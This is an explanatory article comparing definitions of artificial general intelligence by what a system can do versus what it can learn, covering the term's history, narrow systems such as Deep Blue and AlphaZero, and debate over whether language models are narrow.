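# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: learning any task versus being trained for each one

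## How AI systems acquire abilities, and where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to machine intelligence that is broad and not tied to one task, but it has no agreed definition. Some definitions are based on what a system can already do, such as most of the work that people do for pay. Others are based on what a system could learn to do if it had the information and practice that a human learner would get. Both kinds contrast AGI with narrow systems, which can do only the task or few tasks that their builders programmed or trained them for. A chess program is the usual example of a narrow system.

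Whether AGI has arrived depends on which definition is used. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions the field reached AGI several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. How a machine comes to do a task helps explain why the definitions lead to such different conclusions.

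### Ways of getting a machine to play cards

In the card game hearts, four players start with thirteen cards each. One player leads a card, the others must play the same suit if they can, and whoever played the highest card of that suit takes all four cards. Each heart a player takes counts one point against them and the queen of spades counts thirteen, so most of the skill lies in avoiding those cards.

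The oldest way to get a machine to play hearts is for a programmer to write rules, such as discarding the queen of spades whenever you hold it and can't follow suit. The programmer can add search, so that the program scores many possible continuations with a formula. Either way, the knowledge of hearts comes from the programmer, and the program can't play bridge.

A second way is training on labelled examples. Suppose someone has records of a million plays by strong players. Each record pairs a situation (the cards in hand, the cards already gone) with a label, which is the card the expert chose. The programmer feeds the situations into a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. For each situation the network outputs a probability for every card. If it gives the expert's card the probability p, a common measure of its error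 is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to one and grows large as p approaches zero. The training program works out, for each weight w, how steeply the error rises as w rises, and then makes a small correction:

new w = old w − (step size × slope of the error)

It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Nobody writes down the advice about the queen. If the experts tended to give up the queen early, training spreads that tendency across the weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training ends, so the network plays no better in its thousandth game after training than in its first.

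Reinforcement learning needs no expert to copy. The network plays and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make choices that led to good scores more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing against itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simple form of the method to the interviewer Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The system gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of actions before it produces a solution. Something grades the solution, and the training program applies that one grade to every action along the way. No learning happens until the grade arrives. A value function, which estimates partway through how well things are going, can let the system learn sooner. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows that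 something went wrong without having to finish the game.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out differently. Their first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The arithmetic is the same as with the expert's cards, but the label is the token that came next, so nobody has to write labels by hand. The text covers an enormous range of subjects and includes rulebooks for hearts and players' arguments about when to get rid of the queen. A pretrained model can therefore produce the rules of hearts, and plausible play, although no one set out to teach it the game. Sutskever told Patel that part of the appeal of pretraining was that builders did not have to think about which data to use, because they would use all of it.

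Developers do have to choose what to train on in post-training, the later work that shapes a pretrained model for particular uses. One method is fine-tuning, which further adjusts a trained network's weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks that software or people can grade. A company that wanted its model to play hearts very well could build a hearts simulator and add it to the training. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that do little else but produce such training environments, and he suspects that they take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests on which they will later report scores. If he is right, a high score on a task may owe a good deal to practice on closely related tasks.

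The last route does not change the weights. For example, a user tells a trained model that they are playing a variant in which the jack of diamonds takes ten points off a player's score, and the model's later plays take the jack into account. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in what a model can do that comes from material in its input. How much material it can use depends on the context window, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can process at one time. The window has to hold the instructions and the conversation so far, including the model's own output. When the session ends or the text exceeds the window, the model loses the rule about the jack unless other software has saved it and feeds it back in.

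### Turing's child machine

The idea of building a machine that can learn and then teaching it is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a test in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation. Near the end of the paper, he considered how to build a machine that would pass, and guessed that it would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He thought a quicker method of programming was desirable because he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to finish the job, provided none of their work was thrown away.

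Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and other experience. He hoped that the child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program short. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The builder would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another, much as evolution does but with an intelligent experimenter choosing the changes.

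Turing proposed to do part of the teaching with rewards and punishments, and his description is recognisably reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He also saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In Hearts, for example, a player makes thirteen decisions in a hand, but the score is one of only 27 values, from 0 to 26, and so carries fewer than five bits of information (log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75). A typed sentence about the queen of spades carries far more. Turing therefore wanted separate "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give the machine instructions in a language.

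Turing left open how much to build into the child machine beforehand. It might be as simple as possible, or it might come with a complete system of logical inference. He also addressed how a machine can learn when fixed rules govern everything it does, a question that still puzzles people. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a time. In a modern neural network, the procedure for adjusting the weights stays the same while the weights change.

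Turing had little evidence that any of this would work. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He did clearly describe a machine whose range of abilities comes from its capacity to be taught.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon took a different approach at the RAND Corporation from 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented their program, which became known as the General Problem Solver, or GPS. GPS compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation could not yet be applied, making it possible became a new subgoal, and the program repeated the process for that subgoal.

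GPS was general in the sense that its method was not specific to any particular problem. One later version came with two "task environments", one for logic and one for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and its documentation described how a programmer could add another. For each new puzzle, someone had to specify the objects, the legal operations and the differences that mattered. Even with such a specification, hearts would have been a poor fit, because the method suits a single solver who has all the facts, and a hearts player has three opponents whose cards she cannot see.

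In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel credited GPS with solving simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but denied that these were really general problems because the program did no learning. That complaint conflates having a general method, which GPS did, with being able to turn an unfamiliar problem into a description the method could work on, which a person had to do every time. The same chapter describes Cyc, a project from the mid-1980s that aimed for breadth. It too relied on people, with staff typing common-sense knowledge into a database in logical notation.

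### A name for the opposite of narrow

By the 1990s, most AI research focused on specialised problems, with some striking results. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else of interest. Sutskever, who has his own objections to the term AGI, told Patel that it exists mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", which is what people called programs like Deep Blue when they complained about their limits.

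The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was worried about arms races between states whose factories and armies could run themselves. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This definition includes learning but emphasizes replacing people. Gubrud also noted that such a machine could be copied without a 20-year educational process, so an army of them might need only one education, or none, whereas Turing's machine would have to go through something like school.

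Hardly anyone in AI noticed Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing programs were weak, when Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used the term for a claim about whether machines have minds. He had reservations about "general" too, since no real system will be equally good at everything.

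Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. In the preface, they admitted that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term and offered a loose description. An AGI would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and could learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks like playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars.

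The 2007 book that gave the field its name described AGI in terms of both what a system can do and what it can learn to do after its builders have finished. There was little reason to separate the two tests then. No program could do a wide range of things, and it was natural to assume that one that could would have acquired its abilities by learning, as people do. Large language models challenged that assumption, because a model can have a very wide range of abilities on the day of its release and weights that never change afterwards.

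### The two ideas

One idea is of a system that can learn any task a human can learn, from the same information the human would get. The other is of a system whose builders must first prepare it for each task by writing rules, collecting examples or running training for that task.

If someone invented a card game and printed the rules on one page, a person could start playing, badly at first, and improve over an evening of practice. A general system would need only the same page and practice. A network trained on a million expert plays of hearts could not use the rules, and its builders would have to adapt it to the new game. A language model does not fit neatly into either category. It can process the rules and may play quite well by the end of the evening, with no change to its weights. But its ability to use the rules came from pretraining on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime,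 and from post-training on tasks its builders picked, possibly including card games. It is hard to say how much of its skill at the new game comes from the evening's practice and how much from its earlier training.

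## Definitions by what a system can do and by what it can learn

Published definitions of AGI differ over which tasks count and over whether a system must be able to do those tasks or be able to learn them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) classify definitions on two axes. One axis separates AI that can do tasks "out of the box" from AI that can learn to do them. The other covers four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything humans can do that is important. This allows eight kinds of definition, so a machine that could do every paid job on the day of its release would meet one, while a machine that could learn any human skill but had not learned one yet would meet another.

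The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that the question of which definition is correct has no clear-cut answer, and that people can only ask whether one proposed definition is more satisfactory than another. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) recounts how Carnap applied this to probability. Scholars were attacking one another's definitions, and Carnap noticed that some meant how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. He found no broader concept that covered both, so anyone arguing about probability had to say which one they meant. AGI may be a similar case, because whether a machine could replace an accountant this year is a different question from whether it could take up whatever work exists in 2050.

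### Definitions by performance

OpenAI's charter, which states the company's mission and principles, contains one of the well-known definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues collected. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to steer it at every step, and "most" allows for some jobs that the system does no better than people. The definition doesn't specify how the system acquires its abilities, so it would cover a machine trained separately for each occupation.

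Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Unlike OpenAI's definition, this includes tasks that hardly anyone is paid to do, such as following a friend's long story, and excludes physical work such as roofing. It also sets a lower standard of performance, since the system has to do the tasks but need not outperform people.

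*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats AGI as a matter of degree. Its definition combines "broad generality" (a wide range of tasks) with "high performance" (results that match or exceed people's). It also counts learning new skills among the abilities of a general system, so the definition is not based on performance alone.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues developed a much more detailed performance definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They require an AGI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. To test for this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century. The psychologists gave many different tests to many people and used factor analysis, a statistical method,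 to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. They took each group as a sign of an underlying ability.

The resulting ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each contributes up to ten percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills. They also left out specialised professional know-how, because they wanted to measure a human-level mind rather than predict which jobs machines will take over.

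Two of their ten domains involve learning. On-the-spot reasoning covers problems that a person cannot solve by habit alone, and one test is to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on repeated attempts. Memory storage covers lasting changes, such as remembering a user's correction and applying it unprompted in later sessions. GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two models they assessed, scored zero on storage. A system that could not store anything but had full marks everywhere else would score 90%, which would make the gap look small even though the system would not be an AGI by this definition.

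### Definitions by learning

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, combined doing and learning in a 2005 article. He claimed that machines with real human-level AI could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", quoted in the Foresight Institute essay *Robo Habilis*. The test would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample of jobs included roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor.

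That is a test of performance, and *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) reads Nilsson's view as a practical one about replacing people in useful work. But he also wanted machines to reach that performance by learning. In a passage reproduced in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he rejected special-purpose systems in favour of educable ones that "can learn and be taught to perform any of the thousands of jobs" people do.

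Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition does not mention jobs. Such a system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and meets questions and events that its builders did not foresee. A program that plays a game perfectly by looking up each move in a complete table would not be intelligent in this sense, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs and nothing to adapt to.

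*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes a definition closer to everyday use, in which AGI is a machine's capacity to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". Under this wording, a system could qualify before it had learned any of the tasks.

Sutskever contrasted learning with performance most sharply. In November 2025 he told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", meaning that nobody starts out able to do everything. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they fill the gaps through continual learning, acquiring and keeping new skills over a long period. He pictured a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows very little but is eager to start, and who could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel compared this with OpenAI's charter, which he remembered as requiring a system to do every job a human can (the actual wording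 is "most economically valuable work"). Sutskever agreed that he was instead proposing a mind that can learn every job. This mind would be a far better learner than a human, but his definition has the same form as Nilsson's.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and admit they have not yet defined "useful". They do not call it AGI because they doubt that any intelligence is general.

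The grid below also includes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which covers achieving goals in every computable environment, and François Chollet's, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The placements are approximate and based on each definition's wording.

| Scope of tasks | The system can do them | The system can learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | Legg and Hutter | Wang |
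| Anything important | | Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis; Morris and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | The definition quoted in *Human ≠ AGI*; Chollet |
| Anything humans can do that is important | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson's employment test | Nilsson's educable systems; Sutskever |

The grid does not specify whether a system has to manage the tasks all at once or one at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) raises this problem when it considers turning Nilsson's test into a vocational exam for each important job. Probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams, but many unusually able people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each one.

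*Human ≠ AGI* opens with an imagined company that announces a human-level AI. When the system fails at various tasks, its creators reply that most people can't do those tasks either. This reply is reasonable if "human-level" means the level of one person, but evasive if it means everything that people can collectively do. Definitions based on learning partly avoid this problem, because it is at least roughly true that many people can learn any job, even though nobody can do every job.

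### A store of skills and a quick learner

Suppose a company builds a machine that has an expert routine for every job that exists today but cannot learn anything new. Suppose also that another machine, or a person, can read, talk and follow instructions, and could master any trade within a year, but has not started learning one.

The store of skills looks like an AGI on its first day under the charter's definition, but the quick learner does not, because it does not yet outperform anyone at anything. Sutskever's definition includes the quick learner and excludes the store of skills. MIRI imagined a weaker store of skills, a "Kludge AI" made from the best narrow programs of the time, which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. MIRI denied that it would have general intelligence, because it would not necessarily be able to solve unfamiliar problems or transfer what it had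 learned in one field to another. Adding more programs would let it do more tasks well but would not remove either objection. Nilsson (2008) reviewed AI's successes in game playing, speech recognition and expert judgement in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. He asked whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI, but left the question open.

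A little notation makes the relation between the two abilities clearer. Let D be the set of tasks that a system can do today, and let L be the set of tasks each of which it could do after at most a year of instruction and practice. If it forgets nothing, every task in D is also in L, since a task that it can already do needs no practice at all. For the store of skills, L is the same as D. For the quick learner, D is small and L is enormous. If T is the set of tasks that a definition cares about, then

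- a performance definition requires every task in T to be in D
- a learning definition requires every task in T to be in L

If T contains only today's jobs, the store of skills also passes the learning test, because it has nothing left to learn. It fails only when T includes tasks that did not exist when its builders finished, such as a newly invented card game. A learning definition therefore adds something to a performance definition only if it covers tasks that nobody could have prepared the system for.

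New tasks also appear over time. As MIRI notes, Nilsson softened his employment test to ask whether people would be able to automate the jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. If enough new jobs replaced the old ones, a machine with a fixed set of skills that met the charter's definition in one decade would fail it in a later one.

Most jobs involve some learning, which makes it hard to separate performance from the ability to learn. A new receptionist has to find out who works on which floor, and a home health aide has to get to know each patient. A machine that could not take in new facts could not do either job for long, so a machine with only a fixed store of skills is harder to imagine than it first seems. Hassabis's "any cognitive task" also covers learning, since learning something new is itself a cognitive task that humans can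 do. A performance definition with a complete enough list of tasks will therefore include learning. But the ability to learn does not include skill in any trade, because someone who could learn to repair engines can't repair one until they have learned how.

Learning quickly requires some competence, though not in the trade to be learned. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old already speaks a language and can read a manual. Turing had pointed out that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives little information, and a learner with no skills would be in that position.

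### Learning and competence in people

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, that people call a child intelligent because of what the child can learn, but an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. They use one word for both because learning and competence normally go together in people. To show that the two can be separated, Drexler imagines a scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect, a condition that his later AI Prospects essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, calls anterograde amnesia. People would still recognise her as intelligent if she kept coming up with brilliant solutions.

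Separating learning from competence is standard practice in AI, since a released system's weights normally stay fixed. Drexler called the two "dissociable components of intelligence" in an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018).

AI researchers built systems that resemble adult experts before any that resemble a child. A chart in Nilsson's lecture slides, headed "Peter Hart's question", arranges AI's achievements by the age of the person they resemble. It lists a forty-year-old medical diagnostician at around 1970 and a twenty-year-old hot-rod driver at 2005, with only question marks for the date of a ten-year-old human.

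The scientist with amnesia can't retain what she works out, so she shows that high competence does not require lasting learning. It is less clear that she shows competence without any learning, because to solve a new problem she has to take in the details, keep them in mind and drop the approaches that fail. If she couldn't do that, she would be like the store of skills, useful only for problems she had already met.

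Psychologists make a related distinction. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell, the first of the three psychologists in "Cattell-Horn-Carroll", divided general intelligence into two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule in a series of abstract shapes. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill gained through education and experience, typically measured with a vocabulary test. In ordinary ageing, fluid intelligence tends to decline from early adulthood, while crystallized intelligence usually remains stable or grows for decades longer.

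The store of skills has only crystallized intelligence, while the quick learner has a great deal of fluid intelligence. But fluid intelligence differs somewhat from the ability to learn, because a person can solve a puzzle in the morning and forget the solution by evening. Hendrycks and colleagues use a framework with separate domains for on-the-spot reasoning, general knowledge and the storage of new memories. Learning a trade takes reasoning to work out what is new and storage to keep it. Drexler's scientist has the reasoning and the knowledge but cannot store new memories. A language model that learns a card game from its rules and loses it when the session ends is more like her than like the store of skills.

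In people, each kind of intelligence is also evidence of the other. Cattell thought that people use their fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge, so among people with similar schooling, a large vocabulary suggests a good learner. The same inference is unsafe for a machine whose training data contained more text than any person could read. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns more generally that tests designed to tell people apart or to judge whether a person is fit for something can give misleading results when an AI system takes them.

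### Long lists and thorough preparation

Goldfeder and colleagues' main objection to OpenAI's definition is that nobody could finish testing a system against it, because the set of tasks keeps growing. They also call testing skills one by one "a Sisyphean endeavor".

One answer is to test a sample of tasks, just as examiners test medical students on only some diseases. The job list from which Nilsson took his examples was long but finite, with more than 1,500 entries. A better answer, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is to list abilities instead of tasks. They specify what to test but not which questions to ask, so evaluators can use new questions each time.

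A sample of tasks is informative only if success on it goes along with success on the rest. Researchers have a century of evidence about which human abilities go together, but some guesses about machines have been famously wrong. MIRI quotes Newell and two colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also cautioned, more accurately as it turned out, that there might be a trick to chess that was highly effective but quite different from the human method, as the wheel is from the human leg.

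Advance preparation can also make a system seem more general than it is. According to MIRI's essay, an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived, since driving means acting quickly in a complicated and uncertain world. But Google got its cars to drive partly by mapping almost every road, motorway ramp and parking lot in the country in great detail beforehand, so their driving was weaker evidence of general ability than the scientist would have supposed.

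Sutskever gave Patel the example of two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The two would perform similarly on contest problems, but both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that current models are like the first student but more extreme, because their developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

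How much preparation matters depends on what the definition is for. A patient has no reason to mind that her surgeon needed 10,000 hours of practice, and an employer has little reason to mind how a machine came to do the accounts. If builders could prepare a machine for most of the work in the economy, it would meet the charter's definition and affect employment. Preparation becomes a problem when someone uses the machine's score to predict how it will handle work it was not prepared for. A performance definition is less informative to a buyer the more often such work comes up.

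### Judging a capacity to learn

An observer can only infer a system's capacity to learn from what the system does. MIRI's essay includes a test from Goertzel that shows why this is difficult. A robot would count as an AGI when it could enrol in a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students and get its degree. Universities award degrees largely on the strength of exams, so a system whose training data already contained the syllabus might pass them all without learning anything in class.

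Measuring how much each system improves does not settle which is better at learning. Suppose two systems spend an evening on a new card game. One goes from winning 10% of its games to winning 40%, while the other starts and ends at 60%. Only the weaker player improved, but the stronger one may have worked out good play from the rules before the first game, or may have practised something very similar in training.

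Goldfeder and colleagues argue that learning definitions at least come with a clear measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. But an evaluator has to measure that speed on particular tasks, and testing whether a system can learn any job covers as many jobs as testing whether it can do any job. Learning forty trades doesn't prove that a system can learn another. The main advantage of a learning test is that the examiner can invent a task the day before, which makes it much harder for builders to prepare.

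A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor or the time too short. But the definition must include some time limit, or it would admit a system that needed a thousand years to learn plumbing.

It can also be unclear which system is learning. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that this need not require a system that changes itself. A set of AI services could build and train another system for each new task, while every system in use stayed fixed. The services and the systems they built would together be a general learner, even though none of the built systems was one. But if human engineers also count as part of the learner, the definition becomes far too easy to meet, because a programmer with a computer could take on an open-ended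 range of new tasks in 1960. A definition based on learning must therefore specify how much of the preparation people may do.

The practical objection is that users need competence now. A hospital that needs a scan read this afternoon can't use a system that still has to learn how to read scans. Sutskever accepts that releasing such a system would involve a period of trial and error. Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company probably become productive within six months, a delay an employer can tolerate when years of work follow.

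For machines, the wait might matter less. Drexler notes that people pass on knowledge through instruction and study, while AI systems can pass it on by download, so if one copy learned to read scans, every other copy could then have the skill. Patel goes further and imagines copies of one model learning different jobs across the economy and pooling what they have learned. The combined model could do every job, so a system that at first met only a learning definition would come to meet the performance definitions too. That argument depends on pooling, which is a different operation from copying. Copying a trained network is as simple as copying a file, but Patel argues only that combining what many copies have learned separately should be physically possible.

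## Narrow systems, and whether pretraining is task-specific

In AI, "narrow" can describe rules written for one task, a neural network trained for one task, or the specialists produced by a training method that works on many tasks but yields a separate system for each. Chess has examples of all three.

### Deep Blue, a chess network and AlphaZero

Deep Blue ran on rules and search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the design that it shared with other strong chess programs. Experts choose features of a position that matter, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature has a value φ and a weight w, and the program scores a position by adding them up:

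score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

If a chess program counts being a pawn ahead as 1 and having an exposed king as −0.4, it scores a position with both at 0.6. The program then searches a vast tree of moves and replies, assuming that each side picks its best move, and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Nearly everything in this design is specific to chess, so adapting it to another problem takes a lot of human work.

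A network trained for one task contains no such rules. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with about 270 million weights on roughly 525 million chess positions, each labelled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The finished network takes in a position and, without searching ahead, outputs a probability for every possible move. On the chess website Lichess it earned a rating of 1550 in very fast games, better than 48.5% of players. No one programmed it with a rule that exposed kings are dangerous, but it can still only play chess.

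DeepMind's AlphaZero used a more general method. Its network takes a position and produces two outputs, a set of move probabilities p and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search uses both outputs to try out continuations, and the program then plays a move that the search favoured. When the game ends, the result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

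(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where π is the set of move probabilities that came out of the search. The left-hand term corrects the forecast of the result. The other is the error measure from the hearts example, with the program's own search in place of the human expert.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting each from random weights and the rules of the game. They used the same settings for all three, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, the champion shogi program in less than two, and an earlier DeepMind Go program after eight. Training used some 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. The fully trained chess system played 100 games against Stockfish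 without losing any.

### Whether the algorithm or the trained system is general

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program could be both general and strong, and finds it surprising that one architecture can handle games as different as chess, shogi and Go. The algorithm is general in this sense, but each trained network can play only one of the three games, and the Go network, for example, has no output for moving a bishop.

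AlphaZero's shogi network started with random weights, so it got nothing from the chess training. A human chess player who takes up shogi can use some of what she already knows, and can still play chess afterwards. As defined earlier, D is the set of tasks a system can do and L is the set it can come to do. The finished chess network has only chess in both D and L. The algorithm has nothing in D, because it cannot play anything until someone runs it. Only the algorithm together with its chips and engineers has an L that includes chess, shogi and Go.

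The engineers did a much smaller share of the work than Deep Blue's engineers did. They had to supply the rules and a way of representing the board and the moves, but no advice about how to play. The method's search starts from a fully known position, so the card game hearts would need a different kind of search.

Whether AlphaZero is general therefore depends on how much of DeepMind one counts as part of it, much as with Drexler's AI services. The algorithm's ability to learn a new game doesn't help someone who has only a trained network, because the developers would have to do another training run.

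Language models are different because each one uses the same weights whether a user wants a translation or a chess move. Any argument that they are narrow therefore has to be based on how those weights were trained.

### The argument from text prediction

A sceptic can say that developers train a language model for one task, predicting the next word, just as they train a chess network for chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts this but denies that it makes the model narrow. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made the case in 2023, and he repeated it to Musser in 2026. The argument has four steps:

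1. Predicting text is one task.
2. Doing it well requires many abilities, including a command of grammar and considerable knowledge of the world.
3. Those abilities serve tasks that nobody trained the model to do.
4. A narrow system handles only tasks that its builders chose in advance, so a language model is not narrow.

The opening step describes pretraining better than it describes a finished product. Post-training has grown since 2023, and Sutskever told Patel that, according to people on Twitter, companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A model that has gone through both has been trained on one very broad task and many specific ones.

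Training a network to predict text can favour learning other abilities, but only perfect prediction could require them. Suppose a text describes the last trick of a hearts game, card by card, and ends with "so the trick went to". A network that knows only that a player's name comes next can give each of the four players a probability of 0.25, for an error of −log 0.25, or about 1.39. A network that can work out who played the highest card might give the right name a probability of 0.97, for an error of about 0.03. Training favours whatever lowers the error, which could be learning the rule, remembering the passage if it is in the training data, or using any shortcut that usually gives the right name.

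In chess, at least, a model can do well by using shortcuts. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduced KinGPT, a tiny language model with 25 million weights and no ability outside chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, KinGPT did better than recent open models that researchers had trained in chess. Some of those researchers had claimed that such models come to understand the game. If pattern matching is enough to solve the puzzles, a good score on them is weak evidence of understanding.

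*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, gives several examples of models going beyond prediction to other tasks. Models could translate between languages even when their training data had no example translations for that pair. They could also attempt a task defined only in the user's request, such as finding "equiantonyms", or opposites with the same number of letters. The essay calls in-context learning a "meta-task" because it extends a model's range from tasks seen in training to any task someone can describe. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

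The last step relies on a particular meaning of "narrow". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that even a network trained on many tasks at once is narrow if engineers picked all the tasks. They judge generality by whether a system can do things its designers never envisioned, regardless of how well it does them. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together.

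This is a low bar for AGI, and some objections to the argument are objections to how low the bar is. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. Goertzel had been using OpenAI's Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. Both could be right about what current models lack, but that wouldn't show that the models are narrow in Agüera y Arcas's sense. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas goes further in his 2025 book *What is Intelligence?*, claiming that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting, and that language models are truly intelligent.

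### Tasks already in the training data

The strongest doubt about the argument is that models may in fact have been trained on the tasks that "nobody trained for". Pretraining data contains chess games, translations, and riddles with their answers, so a model has had training on riddles even if its developer never decided to provide it. Patel made this point to Sutskever by comparing the model to the student who practises for 10,000 hours, except that the model gets its practice from pretraining without extra effort. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, so when a model makes a mistake, it may be because the data happened to cover that subject thinly.

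*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, are easy to find online, but points out that a model may not have memorised them. It proposes rewording each question without changing the knowledge needed to answer it, then checking whether accuracy falls. One set of rewordings replaces the important names with descriptions.

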